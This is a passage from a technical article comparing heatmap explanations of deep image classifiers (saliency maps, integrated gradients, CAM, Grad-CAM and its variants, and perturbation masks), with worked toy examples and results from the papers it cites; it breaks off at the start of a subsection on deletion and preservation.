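# Post-hoc explanation of deep networks: saliency, perturbation and attention heatmaps compared

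## What a heatmap explanation claims and what it is made from

A post-hoc explanation is an account of a model's prediction, produced after training and without changing the model. For image classifiers, one of the most common forms is the heatmap, which gives every pixel a score meant to show how much it mattered to one of the network's outputs. Patches of an image or words in a text can also be scored. People want these explanations largely because the networks are so large. ResNet50, a standard image classifier, has about 25 million learned parameters, and nobody can follow a prediction through all of them by hand. *Sparks of Explainability* (Fel, 2024), a doctoral thesis on vision models, describes typical uses, such as a clinician checking which part of a scan a diagnosis rested on, or a railway engineer investigating why a network misread its sensor data.

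*RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018), which introduced a method for computing heatmaps, begins with a photograph of several sheep. ResNet50's outputs indicated both sheep and a cow. The heatmap for "sheep" was hot over the white sheep, and the one for "cow" was hot over the single black sheep. In a photograph of two birds, the same network gave 100% to "bird" and 39% to "person", and most of the heat for "person" fell on the left-hand bird.

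Anyone who offers the cow heatmap as an explanation claims that, for this network, photograph and output, the pixels of the black sheep mattered more than the others. Fel writes the general form as a function $\Phi(f, x)$, which takes a model $f$ and an input $x$ and returns one real number for each variable in the input. A higher number means a more important variable. A viewer cannot tell from these numbers whether the animal's colour, outline or size raised the cow output, or whether another black sheep in another field would do the same. Nor can the viewer tell what in the training data caused the result. Petsiuk and colleagues suggest that the network's training images may have included few black sheep, which is a reasonable guess, but they report no count.

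"Mattered" also needs a definition, and the definition varies between methods. *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation* (Fong and Vedaldi, 2017) proposes a way to test any such definition. It treats an explanation as a rule that predicts how the model will respond to certain inputs, so the explanation's faithfulness can be measured as prediction accuracy. If the cow heatmap is faithful, covering the black sheep should lower the cow output much more than covering a white one. Fong and Vedaldi call such a rule local because it covers only inputs near one image.

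### From pixels to a class score

ResNet50 is a convolutional network. Each convolutional layer slides small grids of learned weights, called filters, across its input. At every position it multiplies the values under the filter by the weights, adds the products and a constant, and passes the sum through a simple non-linear function (commonly ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero). The grid of results from one filter is called a feature map. A layer has many filters, so it produces many feature maps, one per channel, and each filter in the next layer runs over all of them at once. Early filters respond to local patterns such as edges, and later ones respond to larger shapes.

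By its last convolutional layer, ResNet50 has reduced a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels to a stack of 7 by 7 feature maps, in which each cell corresponds to a square 32 pixels wide. Any heatmap built from these maps starts as 49 numbers. Software then stretches it to the size of the photograph, which produces the smooth blobs.

The end of the network turns the features into one number per class, the class score $s_c$, also known as a logit. In most classifiers a softmax then converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

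$$p_c = \frac{e^{s_c}}{\sum_k e^{s_k}}$$

Every class's score sits in the denominator, which has a consequence for explanations. Suppose there are only two classes, with a score of 3 for sheep and 2 for cow. The probability of "cow" is about 0.27. Now cover some white wool, and let the sheep score drop to 1 while the cow score stays at 2. The probability of "cow" rises to 0.73, although nothing about the evidence for a cow has changed. A method that tracks the probability will count the wool as strong evidence against "cow", where a method that tracks the class score will give it zero. (The two birds above cannot have gone through a softmax, since 100% and 39% add up to more than one; that network evidently rated each class separately.)

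Many methods also need the gradient of the class score. For a pixel $x_i$ this is $\partial s_c / \partial x_i$, the rate at which the score would change if the pixel's value changed slightly. Backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients during training, delivers the gradients for all pixels in one backward pass through the network, and can stop on the way to deliver them for a feature map instead. Together the gradients give a straight-line approximation of the network near the image $x_0$:

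$$f(x) \approx f(x_0) + \langle \nabla f(x_0),\, x - x_0 \rangle$$

The approximation is good for small changes, but blotting out a whole sheep is a large change, so the gradient may predict its effect poorly.

### Patches, tokens and attention

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer architecture for translating text. A transformer takes a sequence of tokens, such as word pieces, and lets every token exchange information with every other in each layer. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) applied it to images with few changes. The resulting Vision Transformer, or ViT, cuts the image into square patches and treats each patch as a token. A 224 by 224 pixel image with patches of 16 by 16 pixels gives 14 × 14 = 196 tokens. A learned linear map turns each patch into a vector, and the model adds a second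 vector that encodes the patch's position.

An extra token, [CLS], is placed at the front of the sequence and corresponds to no part of the image. It starts as a learned vector, and the classifier uses only its final state. Anything a patch contributes to a class score must therefore reach [CLS] in some layer, which is why attention-based heatmaps focus on that token.

The exchange between tokens is attention. Let $H$ be the matrix whose rows are the token vectors in a layer. Three learned matrices turn it into queries $Q = HW_Q$, keys $K = HW_K$ and values $V = HW_V$, and the layer computes

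$$A = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right), \qquad \text{output} = AV$$

where $d$ is the length of a query or key vector. Each entry of $QK^{\top}$ measures how well one token's query matches another token's key. Dividing by $\sqrt{d}$ keeps these numbers from growing with the length of the vectors, which would otherwise push nearly all the weight onto a single token. The softmax runs along each row, so row $i$ of the attention map $A$ holds positive weights that add up to one, and the new content for token $i$ is the average of all the value vectors under those weights. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, likens this to a memory that one searches by content: the weights pick out the matching addresses, and the values are what those addresses hold. The distinction matters for heatmaps, because a large weight on a token whose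 value vector is close to zero moves almost nothing.

A transformer layer runs several such computations side by side, each with its own learned matrices. These are its heads. It also has skip connections, which add a layer's input back to its output:

$$z' = \mathrm{attention}(z) + z$$

(The formula leaves out a normalisation step.) A token therefore carries its earlier content forward whatever the attention map contains, and the map does not show this. After attention, a small feed-forward network with its own skip connection processes each token separately, which the map does not show either.

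ViT-Base, the smallest of the three models that Dosovitskiy and colleagues list, has 12 layers with 12 heads each, so it produces 144 attention maps for one image, each with 197 rows and 197 columns. A heatmap over the patches condenses these into 196 numbers. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (Chefer, Gur and Wolf, 2020) describes the last step, which keeps the row that belongs to [CLS], drops the entry for [CLS] itself, arranges the remaining entries in the grid of patches and enlarges the grid to the size of the image. The attention-based methods differ mainly in how they merge the heads and layers before that step.

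### Where the scores come from

Heatmaps are made from three kinds of information. Some methods use gradients, feature maps or both, so they need access to the inside of the network. Perturbation methods hide parts of the image and measure how the output changes. Some of these, such as RISE, need only the network's inputs and outputs, so they work on any architecture. Attention methods use a transformer's attention maps, alone or with gradients. Another kind of explanation lists separate attributes, such as "pointed ears", with the measured effect of changing each one, instead of producing a heatmap.

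All of these methods explain a network that already exists. Petsiuk and colleagues contrast them with architectures designed to be interpretable, such as a captioning network with a component that selects a region of the image before each word. Fel mentions classifiers that predict from the input's similarity to stored prototype examples. In such designs, the explanation is part of the computation that produces the prediction, but one has to adopt the architecture, often before training begins. A post-hoc method can be applied to the network as it is, but its explanation comes from a separate computation and can misrepresent how the network made its prediction.

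Attention doesn't fall clearly on either side of this distinction. The weights are part of the model's computation, and Vaswani and colleagues remarked that self-attention might, as a side benefit, yield more interpretable models. But they did not train the weights to serve as explanations. Anyone who uses the weights in a heatmap to show what a prediction was based on is making a post-hoc claim and has to defend it like any other.

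The cow heatmap also covers only one photograph, whereas an account of the model as a whole would apply to every image. Fong and Vedaldi give rotation invariance as an example of a general rule, under which the output stays the same whenever two images differ only by a rotation. One can test such a rule on thousands of images. Someone who looks at fifty heatmaps of black animals may well notice a pattern, but that generalisation is the viewer's own and needs its own test. Questions about training data need other tools. Fel describes influence functions, which estimate how a model would change if one training example counted for slightly more or less. A method of that sort could help assess the guess about scarce black sheep.

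### Faithful to the network, or convincing to a person

Petsiuk and colleagues give the example of a car driving on a road. If a classifier labels the photograph "car" partly because of the road, a correct heatmap will highlight the road as well as the car. When scored against a box that a person has drawn around the car, that heatmap will lose marks for including the road. A heatmap confined to the car would score better, even though it would misdescribe the network.

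Faithfulness, which Fel calls "fidelity", is how well an explanation matches what the model used, while plausibility is how well it matches what a person would expect or find convincing. The two differ whenever a network relies on something a person would not. In one of Fong and Vedaldi's images, for example, the network's output for "chocolate sauce" depended more on a spoon than on the jar of sauce. Agreement with human labels still carries some information. If a classifier relies on the objects themselves, a good heatmap should highlight them, as Petsiuk and colleagues concede when they report a measure of this agreement for their own method. But whether the classifier relies on the objects is usually what one wanted to find out.

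The common measures divide in the same way. The first four in the table below edit the image and run the network again to test faithfulness, though the edit itself can distort the network's output. The last three compare the heatmap with labels people drew. Two of those use intersection over union, which is the area two regions share divided by the total area they cover together.

| Measure | How it works | Better |
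|---|---|---|
| Deletion score | Remove pixels, hottest first; take the area under the curve of class probability | Lower |
| Insertion score | Start from a blurred image and restore pixels, hottest first; take the same area | Higher |
| Positive perturbation | Mask pixels, hottest first, across a whole dataset; take the area under the curve of the network's accuracy | Lower |
| Negative perturbation | The same, coolest first | Higher |
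| Pointing game | Count a hit when the hottest point lies on the labelled object; report the share of hits | Higher |
| Localisation error | Fit a box around the hot region; report the share of images where its intersection over union with the labelled box falls short of 0.5 | Lower |
| Overlap with a segmentation | Treat the heatmap as an outline of the object and compare it with a hand-drawn one, by the share of correct pixels, mean intersection over union or mean average precision | Higher |

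Scores from the deletion and positive perturbation tests are not interchangeable, even though the tests look almost identical. For deletion, Petsiuk and colleagues track the probability of one class until no pixels remain. For positive perturbation, Chefer and colleagues track the share of images that the network still classifies correctly, and count only the results between 10% and 90% of pixels removed. They also run the test twice, once with heatmaps for the predicted class and once with heatmaps for the true class. A method that produces the same heatmap for every class gets the same score both times.

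## Maps from gradients and feature maps: saliency, class activation mapping and Grad-CAM

The simplest way to make a heatmap is to use the gradient of the class score as it stands. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, motivate this with a linear classifier, which multiplies every pixel of an image $I$ by a fixed weight and adds up the results:

$$S_c(I) = w_c^{\top} I + b_c$$

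In such a model, the larger a pixel's weight (ignoring its sign), the more that pixel can move the score. A deep network has no single weight per pixel. Near a particular image $I_0$, though, its straight-line approximation behaves like a linear classifier, and the weights of that classifier are the gradient of the class score at $I_0$. A colour pixel has three such weights, for red, green and blue, and Simonyan and colleagues keep the largest in absolute value:

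$$M_{ij} = \max_{q \in \{R,G,B\}} \left| \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I_{ijq}} \right|$$

The result is a saliency map, which shows how sensitive the score is to each pixel but not in which direction.

Simonyan and colleagues used these maps in the 2013 edition of ILSVRC, a yearly competition on the ImageNet photographs. In its localisation task, a program makes five guesses per image, each with a class and a box. The image counts as an error unless at least one guess has both the right class and a box that overlaps well enough with the labelled one. Their network was trained only on class labels, so they derived the boxes from the saliency maps. They took the colours of the 5% of pixels with the highest saliency as samples of the object, and those of the 30% with the lowest as samples of the background. Because a saliency map may cover only the most distinctive part of an object, they then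 used a colour-segmentation algorithm to separate foreground from background, and drew a box around the largest piece of foreground. Their error was 46.4%, against 29.9% for the winner, which was trained on labelled boxes. This result suggests that the gradient does carry information about where an object is, though the segmentation also contributed.

Fong and Vedaldi object that the linear classifier is a poor motivation for the method, because its gradient is $w_c$ for every image. Photographs of a sheep and an empty field therefore get the same saliency map, which can't explain why the classifier scored them differently. In a deep network the gradient changes from image to image, which reduces the problem, but Fong and Vedaldi think some of it remains. They suggest it as a reason why saliency maps are diffuse and often strong where nothing relevant is visible.

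The trouble comes from the kind of change that a gradient describes. It covers any small change to a pixel, whereas someone who asks for a heatmap usually wants to know what the pixel's present content contributed. Fong and Vedaldi therefore consider only changes that delete content. They multiply every pixel by a mask value $m$, where 1 keeps the pixel and 0 turns it black, and take the gradient with respect to the mask, starting from a mask that keeps everything:

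$$\left.\frac{\partial f(x_0 \odot m)}{\partial m}\right|_{m=(1,\dots,1)} = \nabla f(x_0) \odot x_0$$

Here $\odot$ means multiplication pixel by pixel, so the new map is the gradient times the input. Suppose a linear classifier has weights 2 and 5 for two pixels, and an image has the values 3 and 0 at those pixels. The gradient is (2, 5) for every image. Gradient times input is (6, 0), which is exactly what each pixel added to the score.

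The second pixel in that example is black, and this method always gives black pixels a value of zero. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) point out in *SmoothGrad* that if a classifier correctly recognises a black ball on a white background, its heatmap will never highlight the ball. The multiplication can also copy edges from the photograph into the heatmap, making it look crisp even where the gradient contains no edge.

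### Noise and saturation

A raw saliency map usually looks speckled. The speckles may accurately show that the network relies on scattered pixels, but nobody can tell by looking. Smilkov and colleagues tested another possible explanation, that the gradient fluctuates sharply with tiny changes to the image. They moved in small steps from a photograph to a copy with noise too faint for a person to see. The network classified every image along the way correctly, yet the derivatives for a single pixel varied widely, even relative to the largest derivative in the image. Such fluctuations can occur because a ReLU network is piecewise linear, so its gradient can jump wherever one linear piece meets the next.

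Their remedy, SmoothGrad, adds random noise to $n$ copies of the image and averages the saliency maps:

$$\hat{M}_c(x) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} M_c(x + \varepsilon_i), \qquad \varepsilon_i \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)$$

Smilkov and colleagues got the best results from noise with a standard deviation of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values, and saw little further change beyond 50 copies. After inspecting a random sample of 200 images, they judged that the smoothed maps looked more coherent than the raw ones. They had no ground truth to measure the maps against, and they allow that the sharpening may have causes other than the one they propose. *AdaptGrad* (2024) points out that the added noise also pushes some pixel values outside the valid range, brighter than white or darker than black, which creates further noise in the heatmap. It puts the share of this further noise as high as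 12.6%.

Averaging neighbouring gradients doesn't help when they are all zero. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a network with one input and one ReLU:

$$f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$$

As $x$ goes from 0 to 1, the output climbs from 0 to 1, and after that it stays flat. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, so gradient times input is zero as well, although the input is plainly the reason why the output is 1. The function has saturated. (Something similar can happen when two regions carry the same evidence and either would be enough.)

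Sundararajan and colleagues get around this by choosing a baseline $x'$, an input that stands for the absence of evidence, usually a black image. They then add up the gradients along the straight line from the baseline to the image:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x_i') \int_{0}^{1} \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

These are integrated gradients. In the example, with a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second. The average gradient is 0.5, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives 1, which equals $f(2) - f(0)$. In general, the values for all pixels add up to the difference between the output for the image and the output for the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues call this property completeness. In practice, a computer approximates the integral with a sum over 20 to 300 points on the line.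 If the total for all pixels is far from the difference in outputs, the sum needs more points.

The factor $(x_i - x_i')$ gives zero to any pixel that equals the baseline, so with a black baseline the black ball disappears from the heatmap again. A different baseline can make the ball visible but will also alter the rest of the heatmap. Sundararajan and colleagues advise choosing a baseline that has no recognisable content and gives an output near zero. They say an image of pure noise also qualifies, though black may give cleaner edges.

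They derived the formula from properties that any heatmap method should have, because they couldn't tell from experiments whether a bad result came from the edited images, the network or the method itself. For example, two networks that compute the same function should get the same heatmap, and two inputs that play interchangeable roles and have equal values should get equal shares. Among methods that follow a single path from baseline to image, only the one that follows a straight line has all these properties. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a mathematical taxonomy of such methods, cautions that every proof of this kind fixes the class of methods and the path in advance.

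An example from Sundararajan and colleagues illustrates this caution. A function outputs the smaller of its two inputs, whose baseline values are (0, 0) and actual values are (1, 3). Integrated gradients assign the whole output of 1 to the first input, because it is the smaller one along the entire line from the baseline. Another method, based on the Shapley value from game theory, switches the inputs from baseline to actual value one at a time and averages the resulting changes in output over the possible orders. It assigns one half to each input. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one answer to the other is somewhat subjective.

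Integrated gradients can be positive or negative, and the sign can be informative. In a network that graded eye scans for diabetic damage, the edges of lesions received positive values and their interiors negative ones. Sundararajan and colleagues infer that the network focuses on the boundary of a lesion. A map of absolute values would have highlighted both the edges and the interiors.

Pixel-level maps, however, have often had trouble telling classes apart. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) includes an example in which a photograph of a cat and a dog is processed with guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative values on the way back through the network. The maps for the cat and the dog look almost the same.

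### Class activation mapping

At the end of a convolutional network, the classifier combines the feature maps with different weights for each class, so a heatmap built there can be class-specific. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, work with networks that end in a particularly simple way. A step called global average pooling reduces each feature map $f_k$ of the last convolutional layer to one number $F_k$, and a linear layer turns these numbers into class scores. Zhou and colleagues write $F_k$ as a sum over positions instead of an average, which changes only the scale, and leave out the constant term:

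$$F_k = \sum_{x,y} f_k(x,y), \qquad S_c = \sum_k w_k^c F_k$$

One can put the first formula into the second and then add up position by position instead of feature map by feature map:

$$S_c = \sum_{x,y} \Big( \sum_k w_k^c \, f_k(x,y) \Big)$$

The sum in brackets belongs to one position on the grid, and it is the class activation map, or CAM:

$$M_c(x,y) = \sum_k w_k^c f_k(x,y), \qquad S_c = \sum_{x,y} M_c(x,y)$$

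Take a network with two feature maps on a 2 by 2 grid. The first might respond to whiskers and the second to a long snout:

$$f_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad f_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

The weights for "cat" are (2, −1) and those for "dog" are (0, 2). Pooling gives $F_1 = 4$ and $F_2 = 2$, so the cat score is $2 \cdot 4 - 1 \cdot 2 = 6$ and the dog score is $0 \cdot 4 + 2 \cdot 2 = 4$. The two maps are

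$$M_{\text{cat}} = \begin{pmatrix} 6 & 2 \\ 0 & -2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad M_{\text{dog}} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 4 \end{pmatrix}$$

The values in each map add up to the score for its class. The bottom-right cell contributes −2 to the "cat" score and +4 to the "dog" score. A map of absolute gradients could not show this difference in sign.

This breakdown is exact for the cells of the grid, but not for the pixels of the photograph. Each convolution combines values from neighbouring positions, so a cell's value depends on a wider area of the photograph than the square under it. Software that stretches the grid over the photograph treats each cell as if it described only its own square.

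### What the rebuilt networks achieved, and what they cost

Zhou and colleagues studied three networks. Two of them, AlexNet and VGGnet, end in fully connected layers, which mix all positions together, so their output can't be mapped back to locations in the image. Zhou and colleagues removed these layers. They also removed the last layers of GoogLeNet, increasing its final feature maps from 7 by 7 to 14 by 14 cells, because a finer grid gave better bounding boxes. They then added a 1,024-filter convolutional layer, global average pooling and a linear classifier to each network, and fine-tuned the networks on 1.3 million labelled ImageNet photographs.

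"Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization" turns a map into a box by keeping every cell above 20% of the maximum and drawing a box around the largest connected region. In the toy example, the threshold for "cat" is 1.2, so its box covers the top row. The box for "dog" covers only the bottom-right cell.

On the ILSVRC test set, the rebuilt GoogLeNet had a localisation error of 42.9% with five guesses, lower than the 46.4% from input gradients. Zhou and colleagues put forward a figure of 37.1%, which depends on how the guesses are allocated. They submitted a tight and a loose box for each of the two most likely classes and one loose box for the third, a rule they adopted because it improved results on the validation set. They compare the 37.1% with the 34.2% of an AlexNet trained on labelled boxes. The closeness is impressive for a network trained without boxes, but AlexNet was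 also a much weaker classifier. A GoogLeNet trained on boxes reached 26.7%, and Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that there is a long way to go to match it.

The rebuilding made all the networks worse at classification:

| Network | Classification error before | Classification error after | Localisation error after (five guesses) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGGnet | 31.2% | 33.4% | 45.1% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.9% | 35.0% | 43.0% |
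| AlexNet | 42.6% | 51.1% | 52.2% |
| AlexNet with two extra convolutional layers | 42.6% | 44.9% | 49.5% |

All figures are for the validation set, and classification errors allow one guess unless stated otherwise. Zhou and colleagues say classification accuracy usually fell by 1 to 2 percentage points. That roughly fits the errors with five guesses, which rose from 11.3% to 13.2% for GoogLeNet, but with one guess the loss was about 2 to 3 points. AlexNet lost far more until they added layers to compensate.

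They also compared average pooling with max pooling, which passes on only the highest value in each feature map. In the toy example, max pooling would reduce $f_1$ to 3, and the 1 beside it would make no difference to the cat score. Max pooling therefore does little to train a network to respond to the whole animal once one part produces a high value, whereas with average pooling every matching part raises the score. As expected, a GoogLeNet rebuilt with max pooling was somewhat worse at localisation than one with average pooling (45.3% error against 43.0%), though it classified nearly as well (35.6% error against 35.0%).

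Class activation mapping is fully post-hoc for a network that already ends in global average pooling and a linear layer, as GoogLeNet and ResNet50 do, because anyone can read off the weights and add up the feature maps. Zhou and colleagues also did this with the unmodified GoogLeNet, whose coarser map gave a localisation error of 49.3%. VGGnet has to be rebuilt first, so the heatmaps explain the predictions of the rebuilt network, which shares only some of its weights with the original. The two networks' error rates differ by 2.2 points, so they don't classify all the same photographs correctly. A hospital that had deployed the original VGGnet would learn from such a heatmap how a related model behaves, rather than how its own classifier does.

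### Grad-CAM

Selvaraju and colleagues set out to get the same kind of map from a network without touching it. CAM needs one weight for each feature map and class, and most networks have no such weight to read off. Their method, Grad-CAM, estimates it from the gradient. For each feature map $A^k$ it averages the gradient of the class score $y^c$ over all $Z$ positions, and then forms the weighted sum:

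$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z} \sum_{i,j} \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A_{ij}^k}, \qquad L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\!\left( \sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k \right)$$

Grad-CAM needs only one forward pass and a partial backward pass. The layers after the chosen one can be arbitrarily complex, as long as they are differentiable. Selvaraju and colleagues applied the method to classifiers and to networks that caption photographs or answer questions about them.

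In a network with CAM's architecture, the two methods agree. The class score there is $\sum_k w_k^c \sum_{x,y} f_k(x,y)$, so its gradient with respect to any cell of $f_k$ is $w_k^c$, and the average over the cells is $w_k^c$ again. In the toy example, raising any of the four cells of $f_1$ by one unit raises the cat score by 2, which is the weight that CAM uses. (If the network divides by the number of positions when it pools, every weight shrinks by the same factor, and the factor drops out when software rescales the heatmap for display.)

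Even there, Grad-CAM still differs in its ReLU, which sets negative cells to zero because Selvaraju and colleagues want only regions that support the class. The cat map becomes 6 and 2 in the top row and zero below. Its cells now add up to 8 while the score is still 6, so the heatmap no longer divides the score among the regions. Reversing the sign of the gradient shows the evidence against a class, which in this case is only the bottom-right cell.

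In other architectures the gradient varies from cell to cell, and averaging can lose information. Suppose the gradient of the cat score is 4 at the top-left cell of a feature map, −4 at the top-right cell, and 0 at the other two. The average is zero, so Grad-CAM leaves out this feature map even though the score depends on it.

Grad-CAM heatmaps, like CAM's, are coarse because they have one value per cell of a late layer's grid, which is 14 by 14 for VGG-16. Selvaraju and colleagues choose the last convolutional layer because they expect it to combine high-level content with some spatial information. Earlier layers have finer grids, but the heatmaps they computed from those layers were much worse at separating classes. To add detail, they enlarge the heatmap and multiply it by the output of guided backpropagation. For "tiger cat", the result highlights stripes and pointed ears. But the fine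 lines come from guided backpropagation, whose output looks nearly the same for every class, and only the coarse heatmap determines which of them appear. Randomising a network's weights is one way to test how much these lines depend on training.

On ILSVRC, Grad-CAM with an unmodified VGG-16 had a localisation error of 56.5% with one guess, slightly better than the 57.2% of the rebuilt network with CAM. With five guesses, Grad-CAM was slightly worse, at 46.4% against 45.1%. Since a wrong class counts as a localisation error, some of Grad-CAM's lead with one guess comes from the unmodified network's better classification. VGG-16 got the class right for 69.6% of images and both class and box right for 43.5%, so the box was right in 62% of the cases where the class was, compared with 64% for the rebuilt network. Grad-CAM therefore draws boxes about as well as CAM, and its real advantage is that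 it leaves the classifier unchanged.

Selvaraju and colleagues also tested faithfulness by covering patches of 2,510 photographs and measuring how the score changed. The rank correlation between each patch's effect on the score and its heatmap value averaged 0.254 for Grad-CAM, 0.208 for CAM and 0.168 for guided backpropagation. This order supports their conclusion that Grad-CAM is the most faithful of the three, but a correlation of 0.25 is weak, and someone who used the heatmap to predict which patches matter would often be wrong.

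Even so, a heatmap like this can suggest what to investigate. Selvaraju and colleagues trained VGG-16 to tell doctors from nurses, using 250 pictures of each from an image search engine. It was 82% accurate on a more balanced set of test photographs. The Grad-CAM heatmaps highlighted faces and hairstyles, and the network was misclassifying several female doctors and male nurses. The researchers then counted their training pictures and found that 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. After they added pictures of female doctors and male nurses and retrained the network, accuracy rose to 90%. The heatmaps only highlighted regions of the image. The researchers guessed from them that gender was the cause, then tested the guess with the count and the retraining.

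Selvaraju and colleagues also imperceptibly altered a photograph of a boxer dog and a tiger cat so that VGG-16 gave "airliner" a probability above 0.9999 and "boxer" a probability of about $10^{-20}$. The Grad-CAM heatmaps for "boxer" and "tiger cat" still covered the right animals. They take this as a sign that the method is robust, but it also means that someone shown only the boxer heatmap would see a bright red patch over the dog and not know that the network had given "boxer" almost no probability. Software stretches each heatmap to the same range of colours, so its brightness doesn't show how strong the evidence was or whether the class had the highest probability.

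### Grad-CAM on a vision transformer

A convolutional network has an obvious place to apply Grad-CAM, but a vision transformer has many candidates, and none clearly corresponds to it. *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers* (Wall, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists six in each layer, including the normalised tokens that enter it, the attention weights, the output of each attention head and the tokens that leave. After dropping [CLS], one can arrange the values for the patches in a grid and treat the entries of each token vector as channels. The channel weights can then come from either the gradient averaged over the patches or the gradient at [CLS]. With 12 layers, six places and two kinds of channel weight, ViT-Base has 144 versions of Grad-CAM for one image and one class, not counting different ways to merge the attention heads.

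Using the last layer's output is closest to the original method, but it is one of the worst choices. Because the classifier uses only [CLS], changing a patch token's final state doesn't affect any class score, so the gradient and all the weights are zero. Wall and colleagues found final-layer maps that were nearly blank for this reason. Taking the weights from [CLS] produces a visible map, but it applies them to patch vectors that the classifier never used. Cheng (2025) similarly notes that training never shapes the last layer's patch tokens.

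Earlier layers avoid the zero gradients, since their patch tokens still pass information to [CLS] through attention. But attention also mixes information between patches from the first layer on, so by the middle of the network each patch's vector contains information from all over the image. A grid of these vectors is therefore a less reliable guide to location than a convolutional feature map. Wall and colleagues ran the different versions on a photograph of a terrier that ViT-Base had classified correctly. Some heatmaps highlighted the dog, others its surroundings, and a few looked almost like a negative of the dog. The middle layers often gave more plausible heatmaps than the last layer, but that doesn't make them more faithful. Wall and colleagues present the heatmaps only to illustrate how much the choice of version matters.

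It would matter less if researchers reported which version they used. Wall and colleagues examined 175 papers that applied Grad-CAM or a close relative to transformers, drawn from the main computer-vision conferences, NeurIPS and the journal *IEEE Access*. Of these, 101 cited only the original method or others designed for convolutional networks, 17 cited only a software library, and 13 cited nothing on the subject. Only 26 justified the adaptation or explicitly followed a paper that had. If a paper doesn't name the layer and the weights, readers can't tell whether its author picked the most convincing of many heatmaps, perhaps unintentionally. Methods designed for transformers don't need a substitute feature map. *LeGrad* (Bousselham, Boggust and colleagues, 2025), for instance, takes gradients of the attention maps.

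### The variants and what they repair

Eshghi, Saadatfar and colleagues (2026), in *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision*, review 57 papers that propose or analyse methods of this family. They still regard Grad-CAM and its gradient-based relatives as the fastest and most convenient tools for a first diagnosis. Because they left out papers that merely apply a method, their review is a guide to what researchers have built, and only indirectly to what practitioners run. Most of the variants keep the weighted sum of feature maps and change how they compute the weights:

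| Variant | Change | Problem it addresses | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM++ | Gives more weight to strong positive derivatives | Several objects of one class in a photograph | Noisy or saturated gradients |
| Integrated Grad-CAM | Accumulates gradients along a path, as integrated gradients do | Saturation | Choice of path and baseline; more computation |
| LayerCAM | Weights each cell by its own positive gradient and combines layers | Coarse heatmaps | Choice of layers |
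| Score-CAM | Masks the photograph with each feature map and uses the resulting score as the weight | Unreliable gradients | One run of the network per feature map |
| Ablation-CAM | Removes each feature map and measures the drop in the score | Unreliable gradients | Many runs of the network |
| Eigen-CAM | Uses the main pattern common to the feature maps | Dependence on gradients and on a correct class | Weak class-specificity |
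| Finer-CAM | Explains the difference between two class scores | Features that similar classes share | Choice of the comparison class |

LayerCAM avoids the loss from averaging described above. If one cell has a gradient of 4 and its neighbour −4, LayerCAM keeps the positive gradient and discards the negative one, so the feature map still contributes to the heatmap. Because it works cell by cell, it can also use earlier layers, which have finer grids. Eshghi and colleagues warn that a sharper heatmap is not necessarily a better explanation, since it may only show the wrong evidence in more detail.

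Finer-CAM changes the question. An ordinary heatmap for one species of bird will highlight the wings and beak that a dozen similar species share. Finer-CAM explains why the score for one species exceeds that for another. For the toy network, the weights for "cat rather than dog" are (2, −3), and the map is

$$M_{\text{cat}} - M_{\text{dog}} = \begin{pmatrix} 6 & 2 \\ 0 & -6 \end{pmatrix}$$

which adds up to 2, the gap between the scores. The bottom-right cell, a minor objection to "cat" in the original map, now weighs as much as the strongest evidence in its favour. The answer depends on the comparison, and Eshghi and colleagues note that the method works best when the other class is a visually close competitor.

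No method was best overall in the review. In one comparison on a shared set-up, newer methods did not consistently improve both the insertion and the deletion score. In another, Score-CAM and Ablation-CAM placed more of their heat inside the labelled boxes than Grad-CAM did, which shows better agreement with human labels but not whether they are more faithful to the network. Both are also slow. The last layer of ResNet50 has 2,048 feature maps, so a full Score-CAM heatmap can take about that many runs of the network, while Grad-CAM needs one forward pass and a partial backward pass. Later versions avoid most of this computation. gScoreCAM uses gradients to select promising feature maps and scores only those, which made it about eight times faster on CLIP, a model that matches images with text. ReciproCAM perturbs positions within the feature maps instead of masking the photograph, and its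 developers report that it runs 148 times as fast as Score-CAM.

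## Learning which region to hide: Fong and Vedaldi's masks and extremal perturbations

A gradient can't reliably predict the effect of covering a whole sheep because the change is too large, so Fong and Vedaldi hide part of the photograph and run the network on the result. They use an optimiser to search for the smallest hidden region that makes the output drop sharply.

The search follows from Fong and Vedaldi's idea that an explanation is a rule whose accuracy can be measured. For a classifier that recognises robins, one such rule is "the output is positive exactly when the image shows a robin." This rule is easy to understand and its error rate is the classifier's own, but anyone who already knows what the classifier is for learns nothing from it, so a good rule must also be informative. An output that stays the same under rotations of up to 30 degrees also stays the same under rotations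 of up to 10, so a rule about rotation should give the largest angle for which it holds. For a heatmap, the rule is that the output drops when a particular region is hidden. Hiding the whole photograph would nearly always lower the output, so the informative rule names the smallest region that has this effect.

### Deletion and preservation

Nobody can take a region out of a photograph without putting something in its place. Fong and Vedaldi try three fills: an average colour, random noise and blur. For colour and noise, pixel $u$ of the edited image $x_m$ is a mixture of the original and the fill $r$:

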